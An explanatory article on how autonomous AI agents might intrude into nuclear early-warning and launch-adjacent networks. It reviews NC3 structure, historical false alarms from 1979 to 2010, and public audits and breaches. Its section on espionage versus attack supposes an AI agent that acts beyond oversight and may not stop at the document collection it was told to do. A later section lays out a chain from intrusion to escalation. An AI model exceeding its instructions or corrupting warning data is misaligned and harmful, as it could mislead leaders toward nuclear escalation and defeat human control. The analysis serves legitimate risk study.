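# Cyber intrusion by autonomous AI agents into nuclear early-warning and launch-adjacent systems

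## What are early-warning and launch-adjacent systems?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and equipment through which a nuclear-armed state learns of an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. Its early-warning systems are the satellites, radars and processing centres that detect missile launches and report them to leaders. Other parts connect a head of government with military commanders, or hold the plans they would choose from. A warning satellite or a conference line cannot fire a weapon, but the people who can order a launch depend on such equipment for nearly everything they would know in the first minutes of an attack. An intruder without launch authority could therefore affect their decisions by changing what they believe or making them doubt that their orders will arrive.

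The worry is old. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American system, recounts that President Ronald Reagan reportedly asked his advisers pointed questions about hackers and nuclear networks after watching the film *WarGames*. The intruder could now be an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little or no human direction between steps.

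### What NC3 does

Most of what is public concerns the United States. Some estimates put the American architecture at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The Department of Defense described what all this equipment is for in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, which gives five functions:

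- Detection, warning and attack characterisation: noticing a launch, then working out what it is, how large it is and where it is going.
- Adaptive nuclear planning: fitting the available options to the crisis at hand, so that the president does not have to choose only from plans written years before.
- Decision-making conferencing: bringing the president and senior advisers into one secure conversation, wherever they happen to be.
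- Receiving and executing presidential orders.
- Enabling the management and direction of forces, which means keeping bombers, submarines and missiles ready and under control.

Only the fourth is about the order itself. The rest is knowing, planning, talking and keeping the forces in hand. (An older official list uses different words for much the same ground. The Trump administration's own review was still forthcoming in August 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) previewed it.)

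The five functions serve two aims, which officials call "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever be launched or detonated by accident or without the president's authority (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Hays gives the technical terms as positive control for "always" and negative control for "never".

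These aims conflict. An extra lock or a second signature makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it also adds a point where a genuine order could stall. During the Cold War the United States had to build both safeguards against unauthorised use and arrangements to guarantee retaliation even if an attack had killed the national leadership. An intrusion could undermine either aim. It could cause an unauthorised launch, which is the scenario popular accounts of nuclear hacking dwell on. It could also stop genuine orders from getting through, and a state that suspects its orders will fail has a reason to act sooner than it otherwise would.

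### One warning, from sensor to president

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. Early-warning systems then apply fixed rules to identify the launch and the missile's trajectory, and pass the result to human operators for validation, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Later in the flight, ground-based radars detect and track the missile.

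The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, divides the early-warning process into four steps. In surveillance, sensors detect and report events. In correlation, the system combines the sensor reports with one another and with intelligence. In warning, automated displays show the event, and staff check it by voice with the sensor sites. Assessment falls largely to the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, who judges from the sensor data how likely it is that North America is under attack. That judgement then goes by emergency conference to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

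By the time a president hears of an event, staff have spoken to the sites that reported it and a senior general has formed a view. This early human review protects against bad data, though only a handful of people have to believe the data.

Another protection is dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, should confirm a warning. The standard pair is infrared satellites and radar. Something that fools an infrared sensor, such as an odd reflection of sunlight, will not normally produce a matching radar track. Public documents leave it a little unclear how binding the rule is. Hays writes of a requirement "mandating independent confirmation", while the department's chapter says only that two sources help clarify the situation and make the assessment more credible. Hays also allows that a report from the current infrared satellites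 might be enough on its own to wake the president. The most likely reading is that one sensor can start the process and that commanders want two before they call something an attack.

The rule also guards only against sensor errors, and errors can enter the data after it leaves a sensor. A training tape caused a false warning in 1979, and a failed computer chip caused false warnings in 1980.

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, depending on the missiles' launch point and path, and at only minutes for some submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic weapons. The president has less time than that to decide, because some of it goes to detecting the launch, correlating and assessing the data, and convening a conference, and more is needed afterward to send an order. In the American procedure, a first conference weighs the warning data, a missile attack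 conference follows if the evidence of a launch grows stronger, and an execution conference oversees sending the orders.

A president may not have to decide inside that window. The United States does not say publicly whether it would retaliate on confirmed warning, wait for the first detonations, or absorb the whole attack before replying, and Hays describes this vagueness as deliberate. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the timeline may shrink to minutes in a launch-on-warning scenario, while leaders could deliberate for days or weeks in other crises. False information could do harm on either timescale, but there would be less time to detect it on the shorter one.

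### What "launch-adjacent" covers

A launch-adjacent system informs, carries or supports the decision to fire a weapon but cannot fire one itself. These systems include early-warning systems, conference links, the software that helps commanders compare options, and the radio and satellite links that carry orders and reports. The category also includes many networks that no official would list under NC3. For example, an intelligence estimate written on an ordinary classified network may eventually reach the president's conference. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, uses the similar phrase "nuclear-adjacent systems" for intelligence and surveillance sensors, conventional weapon systems and ordinary military information networks. He notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that even the fullest official descriptions omit a "staggering number" of others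 that feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it.

The term excludes the weapon, its locks and the authority to fire. The locks on American weapons, called permissive action links, are electronic devices that keep a warhead from being armed without the right code. Only the president has the authority to order a launch, and he must prove his identity before an order counts. An intruder is much less of a worry here, but these protections do little to address intrusion into the systems the term does cover, because they establish only that an order is genuine, not that the reasons for it are true. If a president acted on false information, the order would still be genuine and the locks would still open. The US policy of keeping a human "in the loop" on nuclear use has the same limit, since it doesn't ensure that the person deciding has accurate information.

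A launch-adjacent system can also have a direct launch role. The Navy's E-6B aircraft, for example, does launch-adjacent work when it relays presidential orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews, but it can also launch land-based missiles itself if the ground control centres are out of action.

A bigger complication is entanglement, the sharing of sensors, links or platforms between nuclear and conventional missions. Drawing on a US government audit, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that most American NC3 systems support both. For example, the military certified the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites for nuclear orders, but in practice they mostly carry conventional traffic. Some missile-warning radars also serve missile defence. A foreign service trying to read ordinary military messages could therefore enter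 a nuclear system unintentionally, and defenders who discovered the intrusion would have no obvious way of telling that it was unintentional.

### Other nuclear states

Russia's system resembles the American one in age and scale, with hundreds of Cold War components linked under a single decision-maker. China's is simpler and has less old hardware, so it can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan run smaller, more centralised systems under collective bodies. India's has a political council, chaired by the prime minister, and an executive council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority relies on a military-run staff, the Strategic Plans Division. These descriptions come from Saltini and colleagues, who cover who is in charge in far more detail than how warnings are transmitted.

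British submarines carry "letters of last resort", in which the prime minister tells captains what to do if they lose all contact with home. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Even less is publicly known about France, North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Even in the United States, the rules for certifying NC3 equipment are secret. Open-source analysis of this risk is mostly about the United States. Shanahan's remark that the line between nuclear and other systems is blurrier in some other states is a reason not to assume that they are safer.

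### Escalation, espionage and attack

Nuclear danger can grow in several ways, and the differences affect what an intrusion could plausibly cause.

Deliberate escalation means knowingly intensifying a conflict. For example, a government losing a conventional war might explode one nuclear weapon over empty sea to frighten its enemy into stopping.

Inadvertent escalation results from acts that were not meant to escalate a conflict, usually because the other side misreads them. Suppose one army disables a satellite to cut off its opponent's troops. The opponent also uses that satellite for nuclear orders, so it mistakes the loss for the start of a nuclear strike and readies its missiles.

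Accidental use is nuclear use that no authorised leader chose. A fault that fired a missile during maintenance would count.

Safeguards against accidental and unauthorised launch would not stop a leader from ordering retaliation against an attack that is not happening, because the order would be deliberate and authorised. If the false evidence of an attack came from an intrusion that whoever was responsible for it never meant to be escalatory, the result would be the worst form of inadvertent escalation. This risk is the main reason to care about systems that cannot fire weapons themselves.

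An intrusion can be espionage or an attack. Cyber espionage copies information and leaves the system working as before, while a cyberattack changes data, interrupts a service or breaks something. Both begin with someone gaining access, so a defender who finds an intruder in a warning network may not be able to tell which it is. Even an intruder who has only read files could have been preparing to alter them. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled interference with parts of NC3 could look like an attack on the country's nuclear capability, and that the victim might blame the wrong party. The Congressional Research Service reports that US defence officials have said an attack on American NC3 would be highly escalatory, so mistaking espionage for an attack could have serious consequences.

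An AI agent makes the purpose of an intrusion harder to judge. Ordinary malware follows instructions written beforehand, sometimes with further commands from a human operator, and investigators who take it apart can often work out what it was built to do. An agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps as it learns about its surroundings, so its code may reveal little about what it would have done next. Shanahan, who is mainly concerned with militaries adopting agents for their own use, writes that agents' capacity to take initiative and act without oversight makes their behaviour difficult to predict or control. The same applies to an agent used against someone else. A government that truthfully says it told the agent only to collect documents may not know whether the agent stopped there, and the other side has even less reason to believe the assurance.

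### The steps from intrusion to harm

For an AI agent's intrusion to make nuclear war more likely, several things have to happen in order.

1. An agent gets into a launch-adjacent system, because someone sent it there or because it strayed.
2. It alters information, blocks it, or is discovered. Discovery alone can be enough, even if the agent has touched nothing.
3. People misread the result. They take false data for a real launch, a silent link for a destroyed one, or a spy for a saboteur.
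4. The checks fail to correct them. The second type of sensor, the call to the radar site, the commander's judgement and any contact with the other government all leave the mistake standing.
5. A leader takes a more dangerous step. This need not be a launch. Raising the alert level, dispersing missiles or giving commanders advance authority to fire would each leave the next mistake with less room.

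The evidence varies widely between the steps in this chain. Evidence on the first step comes from government audits and measured tests of AI agents, though the tests were on other kinds of network. Evidence on the second comes mostly from what intruders have done elsewhere. The third and fourth have a historical record of false alarms. None of these ended in a nuclear launch, which is some evidence that the checks work, but it is unclear how much luck was involved. There is no direct evidence on the last step when it means nuclear use, because no state has ever fired a nuclear weapon in response to a mistaken warning. The only evidence is indirect, from theory, war games and the behaviour of leaders in lesser crises.

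Because every step has to occur, the chances multiply. If each of the five steps had an even chance once the one before it had happened, the full chain would occur about 3% of the time, and a single unlikely step would make it much rarer. That is reason for some calm about any one intrusion. But the later steps tend to become more or less likely together. Hays's illustration of a nuclear first strike opens with months of cyberattacks, failed diplomacy and ambiguous heat readings from satellites before anyone has launched a missile. In those conditions staff are more willing to believe a warning, have less time to check it, and answer to a leader whose forces may already be on alert. An intrusion that would be treated as a technical nuisance in calmer times could then meet weaker resistance at three steps at once.

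## What have past false alarms and failures shown?

No intruder is publicly known to have caused a nuclear alarm. The closest evidence comes from faults and misunderstandings in which test software, a failing chip, sunlight or a research rocket set off alarms, and the people watching for attacks had minutes to work out what was happening. Declassified memos and a Senate inquiry document the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 almost minute by minute, while accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rely largely on what participants said later.

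### The 1979 training data

On 9 November 1979 the warning screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow crossed into the live display. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, calls that account a distortion and notes that NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

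Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a secret report attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a memo by William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from some sensors as well as the processed picture from NORAD, and within sixty seconds they had noticed signs that didn't fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed none of the 200-odd submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Officers ruled the warning false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's formal assessment at eight. By the end, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

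Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also moved. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown is probably right, since he was writing in secret to his own president, and the following June he openly reported that bomber crews had started their engines. According to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection of records, Brzezinski's deputy called Brown's report an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball", and Carter wrote that the alarm "should have been reported to me immediately".

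The best-known story about the November false alarm is less certain. In it, Odom wakes Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, calls again to report 2,200, and calls a third time to say it was a false alarm. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says Brzezinski was one minute away from recommending retaliation to Carter. But three calls would be hard to fit into six minutes, and the National Security Archive gives the number of missiles on the November screens as 1,400. The figure 2,200, made up of twos and zeros, looks much more like a product of the June 1980 fault, which did happen at night. The story may therefore describe a real scare but give the wrong date.

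### The 1980 component failures

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began turning some of the zeros into twos.

The first incident, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. SAC phoned NORAD, whose own screens showed nothing because they received their data by another route. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, lists 2,020 missiles on SAC's display six minutes after the first ones appeared, and 200 on the Pentagon's after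 twelve minutes. The Pentagon screen then showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's emergency aircraft taxied into position for take-off. A similar command aircraft in the Pacific did take off. The Senate inquiry by Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that the Pentagon's duty officer had convened a higher-level conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Convening it automatically set the Pacific crew in motion, and they took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

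SAC stood its crews down after 33 minutes. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that the alarm had lasted about three minutes. The shorter figure probably covers how long anyone was in doubt, and the longer one how long the precautions took to unwind. On 6 June engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. A software fix installed after the first alarm failed to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

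Hart and Goldwater list three signs of the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The senators concluded that "in no way" had the country been close to nuclear war. Brown agreed but called the situation "very serious". Five years later the GAO, Congress's audit agency, testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These verdicts are compatible, because starting a bomber's engines is a reaction but is still very far from a launch. After the incident, SAC changed its rules so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

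### How common were false warnings?

Hart and Goldwater cite official counts showing that American command posts held 1,544 routine "missile display conferences" in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Many of these 3,703 conferences dealt with harmless heat sources detected by satellites, or with sensors that staff were repositioning, so the total is not a count of false attacks, though people often misread it as one. Another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 evaluated possible threats to North America. Only four cases over the whole period reached the next level, the threat assessment conference, and no case had ever reached the level above that, which would have brought in the president.

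The number of false alarms is much smaller under a stricter definition. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), Brzezinski told Carter that there had been seven since 1960. But Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

One of the four threat assessment conferences is little known but perhaps more instructive than the November alarm. Early on 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile was about to land off Oregon. The radar was tracking an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes listening to NORAD repeat its confidence and wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Procedure technically required the duty officer to bring Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman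 of the Joint Chiefs into the call. He held off out of caution because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted moment of impact passed.

The problem continued after the repairs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the warning system as real data on 5 March 1980 and again the next day, when an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly. Observers were watching both tests, and no forces reacted. In 1985 the GAO reported that false events "have not stopped".

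### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight glaring off clouds had triggered the reports (UPI, 2019). According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the satellites' designers had tried to prevent this by choosing orbits from which a rising missile would stand out against black space, with the thick atmosphere at the Earth's edge dimming reflections from clouds and snow.

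Petrov later said he had no proof that the alarm was false. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that was still new. Soviet radars showed nothing, but missiles from America would not yet have risen above their horizon. He became sure only after the missiles should have arrived.

Political tension made the 1983 alarm more believable. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and that senior Soviet figures feared such a strike in 1983, to varying degrees.

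How close the 1983 false alarm came to causing a launch is disputed. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him would probably have waited for radar confirmation, so popular accounts probably overstate his role when they say he prevented a war single-handedly. But a confident report of an attack would have reached leaders who already feared one. Without a published Soviet inquiry, the evidence shows little more than that Petrov removed a serious risk and was one of several safeguards.

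### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice never reached the crews. Inter Press Service reports that President Boris Yeltsin later said he had activated his nuclear command system. The alarm ended within minutes, once radar tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

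People who call this the nearest miss since the Cold War rely heavily on Yeltsin's statement. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya at the time and had reason to want to look in command, and some specialists doubt that his advisers ever took the possibility of an attack seriously. Russia also had satellites watching the American missile fields, which presumably showed no launches. If the activation happened as he described, it was a serious step but still well short of a decision to fire.

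This case differs from the others because the radar had correctly detected a rocket. A second kind of sensor would have confirmed the launch, so dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, could not correct a mistake about the rocket's purpose. Passing a message to the right people would have corrected that mistake.

### Fifty silent missiles, 2010

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at a base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for between 45 minutes and an hour. The crews could not monitor the missiles properly or command them by the normal route, although an airborne crew could still have launched them. The Air Force later traced the fault to a badly installed circuit card.

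Nothing dangerous followed, but it is hard to credit any particular safeguard for that. No screen showed an attack and there was no crisis, so engineers had time to treat the silence as an engineering problem. The incident is therefore poor evidence of what officers would conclude if the same missiles went silent during a confrontation.

### Caution or luck?

Operators recognized the false alarms of 1979 and June 1980 mainly by checking sensor data that had bypassed the fault. In 1983, the main safeguard was one officer's doubt about the warning, despite the political mood, and in 1995 it was a few more minutes of radar tracking.

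Hart and Goldwater saw caution in this record because the machines had erred but "the human part correctly evaluated it". Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings of Attack Nearly Led to War* makes the same case from their report. The case has considerable support. The president was never brought into a conference in any of the American alarms, and NORAD had learned enough from November 1979 to launch no fighters in June 1980. Wright suggests that low tension helped staff doubt the 1979 warning, but officers still reached the right answer within minutes in June 1980, when Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and relations were bad.

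Luck may have helped keep the false alerts from ending badly. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, points out that they could have gone worse if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. Such a coincidence was plausible, because Soviet forces launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands on 14 March 1980, eight days after the switch error in Australia. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, notes that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Sagan also thinks that officials who blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoid asking why the system let such small faults spread so far. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* supports him, citing poor management and inadequate computers as causes.

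The other side's reaction was also a matter of luck. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as propaganda. It may partly have been, but the other side may see aircraft that take off in response to a false warning. When journalists asked in 1980 whether such an alert could set off a chain reaction, a US defence official would only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

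The number of past alarms can't settle the argument. Suppose every serious alarm has the same chance, p, of ending in a launch. The probability that n alarms pass without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the record rules out, at the 95% level, only values of p that make this smaller than 0.05. For the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, that excludes only chances above about 53%, and for the 147 lower-level conferences on possible threats, it excludes those above about 2%. The true chance was surely far below 53%, but the reason to think so is how the checks worked, not the number of alarms. The record also suffers from survivorship bias, because if one of these alarms had ended in a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to compile it.

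The record is strong evidence that trained staff reject a warning when working sensors contradict it. It is much weaker evidence of how they respond when the sensors seem to support the warning, because there have been few such cases.

### What a deliberate deception would change

In June 1980, a failing chip produced missile totals that jumped about and screens that disagreed, so officers recognised that the warning was false. Someone faking an attack would have reason to avoid such contradictions, so a consistent warning would be weaker evidence against deception than against a random fault. The closest recorded case to a designed deception is the 1979 simulation, which its makers had written to resemble a real attack. Officers recognised the mistake in about a minute because they could check the warning against sensors that the error had not affected. The value of that check against an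 intruder would depend on how good their reasons were for trusting the sensors.

A deception would also be more likely than a fault to come during a crisis. Faults occur at random and most days are calm, so most faults have reached people who were not expecting war. An intruder, whether a person or an AI agent, who corrupted data by mistake might cause something closer to the confusion of 1980, but could also do so during a crisis.

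Even obviously false warning data can do harm. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead staff to ignore a real one. Doubt about the data protected people in these cases, but it would be dangerous in a real attack. An intruder could create that doubt without making a convincing missile appear on a screen.

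## What weaknesses in nuclear-adjacent networks are on the public record?

An intruder has to get into a network before planting false data or doubt there. American officials have asked how hard that would be since at least 1983. Three kinds of evidence bear on the question and are easily confused. A breach of a business network means someone reached the computers an agency uses for e-mail and documents. A bad audit means an agency manages its security poorly, which may or may not have let anyone in. Proof that outsiders can enter a system that carries warnings or orders would be much more serious.

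The public record includes several breaches of business networks and much criticism of management. It includes one reported intrusion into warning and command systems, by government testers who got into the Pentagon's command centre in 1997. No government has publicly confirmed that anyone has broken into a missile-warning system or a link that carries launch orders.

### Reagan's question, 1983

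President Reagan once asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about the plot of *WarGames*, according to Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory*. In the film, a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by dialling into a military computer. Reagan asked, "Could something like this really happen?" His question led to an early high-level review, and a week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

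President Reagan signed the directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) in September 1984, after fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings. In it he called government computer and communications systems "highly susceptible" to interception and unauthorised access. He set up a steering group of cabinet members and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, responsible for assessing government systems and setting minimum standards for them.

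This probably doesn't amount to an official finding about nuclear systems. The directive covers government systems that handle sensitive information of any kind. Its public text, from which officials cut at least one passage, mentions no nuclear or early-warning system. Vessey may have been talking about military computers in general, and his words come from a book published more than thirty years later.

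Members of Congress objected to giving the NSA so much power over civilian computers. According to *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, officials all but abandoned the directive, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 left the NSA in charge of military computers only.

### Eligible Receiver, 1997

From 9 to 13 June 1997 the US military held its first large exercise in responding to an attack on its computer networks. A team from the NSA played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The team simulated an attack on civilian power and telephone systems and carried out a real one on defence networks, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's declassified briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*.

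The team had prepared in secret for three and a half months, according to Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016). Using only commonly available hacking tools, it broke into many computers, changed and removed data, and interrupted e-mail and telephone service. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) quotes the team's chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, who recalled that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" although his side had done only about 30% of what it could. Martelle concludes that the intrusions seriously degraded military command and control.

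The team's priority targets included the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon command post whose screens had falsely shown incoming missiles in 1980. SC Media's *Book ‘Dark Territory’ chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems* summarises Kaplan's account, in which the team hacked into the centre on the first day. This is the closest case on the public record to outsiders penetrating a nuclear command system, but it isn't very close. A command centre has many computers, and reading its office e-mail would be a far smaller feat than altering its missile display. Nothing in the Joint Chiefs' briefing indicates that the team reached warning data or the means of sending launch orders.

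The same briefing lists an inadequate "indications and warning" process among the main observations. In context, the phrase refers to warning of computer attacks, not of missile attacks. The military had little ability to detect computer attacks and even less ability to trace them.

A real case soon confirmed this. For most of February 1998, intruders broke into Defense Department computers at bases across the country while American forces were preparing for possible operations in the Gulf. Officials thought hackers were the most likely explanation, but their worst case was a coordinated strategic attack connected with the Gulf. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on the attackers, two 16-year-old boys in California who may have had a foreign mentor. The boys had done no serious damage, but the case is worrying for nuclear risk because the United States could not rule out an enemy state's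 involvement for more than three weeks of a tense month.

In December 1998 the Pentagon created its first joint command for defending networks, which eventually grew into US Cyber Command.

### The Defense Science Board, 2013

Eligible Receiver was a test against ordinary tools. Fifteen years later the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the secretary of defense independent advice, asked whether American systems would keep working under attack from the most capable states. Its 24-member task force spent 18 months on the question and heard more than 50 briefings for *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013).

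The task force sorted attackers into six tiers. The bottom two mostly use known flaws, and the middle two can find new ones. Attackers in the top two can spend years and billions of dollars creating flaws in systems that are otherwise well protected. The task force thought only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had reached that level.

Its main conclusion was that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under a top-tier attack. The country also had reason to doubt that they would work under attack from much weaker adversaries. In exercises, small teams of testers with a few days and tools from the internet disrupted military units so badly that the organisers typically had to restart the exercise without the intrusion.

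The task force found, more narrowly, that the military had not assessed most of its nuclear systems from end to end against a top-tier cyberattack, though it regularly evaluated the deterrent for reliability and readiness. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the question for land-based missiles. The finding leaves open whether the unassessed systems are vulnerable. The task force asked the secretary of defense to make Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, responsible for ensuring that NC3 and the weapons' delivery systems would remain available under such an attack. Congress has since required regular cyber assessments of NC3 by law.

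The task force still expected deterrence to hold. It argued that only a few states could mount a top-tier attack, that those states had a great deal to lose, and that the United States would probably be able to identify who was behind an attack on that scale. If AI agents gave smaller states or private groups some of the same skill, such attacks would no longer be limited to a few states, and the new attackers might have less to lose.

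### Audits since 2022

Most of the detailed public audits since then have covered the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that designs, builds and maintains American warheads. The NNSA doesn't operate the warning satellites or send launch orders, so its failings provide little direct evidence about whether an intruder could disrupt either.

For GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), auditors checked whether the agency followed six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously. Results differed by type of equipment:

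- On ordinary computers, including those used for weapons design, the NNSA had fully adopted four of the practices and its contractors three.
- For the equipment that runs factories and buildings, the NNSA had fully adopted none.
- For computers inside weapons or in contact with them, it had adopted most of the practices or was moving towards them, but it had no strategy for the risks particular to weapons.

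Three of the seven contractors that run NNSA sites did not believe they had a contractual duty to oversee their subcontractors' security.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) found that the NNSA was still in the early stages of listing and assessing its individual systems. Officials thought there might be hundreds of thousands of digital systems in the agency's factories and buildings, including about 46,000 at one plant. They had no estimate for computers in weapons, partly because the agency had not yet agreed on an official definition. Only one of the eight sites had finished dividing its most important capability into separate systems, assessing each one and working out how to reduce the risks. When the NNSA traced a fictional weapon through its whole life, it also discovered that it lacked realistic models of the cyber threats to its weapons.

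Some of these findings are less alarming than they sound. The NNSA had detailed information on every component in every warhead, but no list organised around cyber risk. GAO has since closed all nine of its 2022 recommendations as implemented, after the NNSA issued new directives, plans and a strategy for weapons. The closures don't show how well any network would withstand a capable intruder, because GAO reviewed management and did not try to break in.

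The DoD Inspector General announced the audit closest to this subject in *Project Announcement* (2026), dated 12 January. The audit was to assess how effectively the military had reduced cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems, but the Inspector General appears to have published nothing further on it by early December. The announcement isn't evidence of a weakness, and "high-risk" could mean either that a system is easy to attack or that its failure would be especially harmful.

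The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force*, published in May 2026, examined Air Force sites that the military classes as critical infrastructure. It was not specifically about nuclear systems. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, the auditors found that the Air Force had made progress, but that staff shortages and poor communication had left some high-risk weaknesses unresolved.

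### Break-ins at the NNSA, 2020 and 2025

Intruders have entered the NNSA's networks at least twice. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in software from SolarWinds, which thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack* reported that a Department of Energy spokeswoman had confirmed the campaign affected NNSA business networks. E&E News' *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*, citing Politico, reported that the victims also included Sandia and Los Alamos, two of the laboratories that work on American nuclear weapons.

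In the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), a spokeswoman said the malware was "isolated to business networks only" and had not affected essential national security functions, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration. She was speaking early in the investigation and qualified her statement with "at this point".

In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to get into hundreds of organisations. Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) reported that the Energy Department's press secretary confirmed the NNSA was one of them. The reassurance about what the intruders reached is weaker than in 2020 because it comes from an unnamed person, who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to be compromised,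 according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025). The department said it was "minimally impacted", partly because of its heavy use of Microsoft's cloud service.

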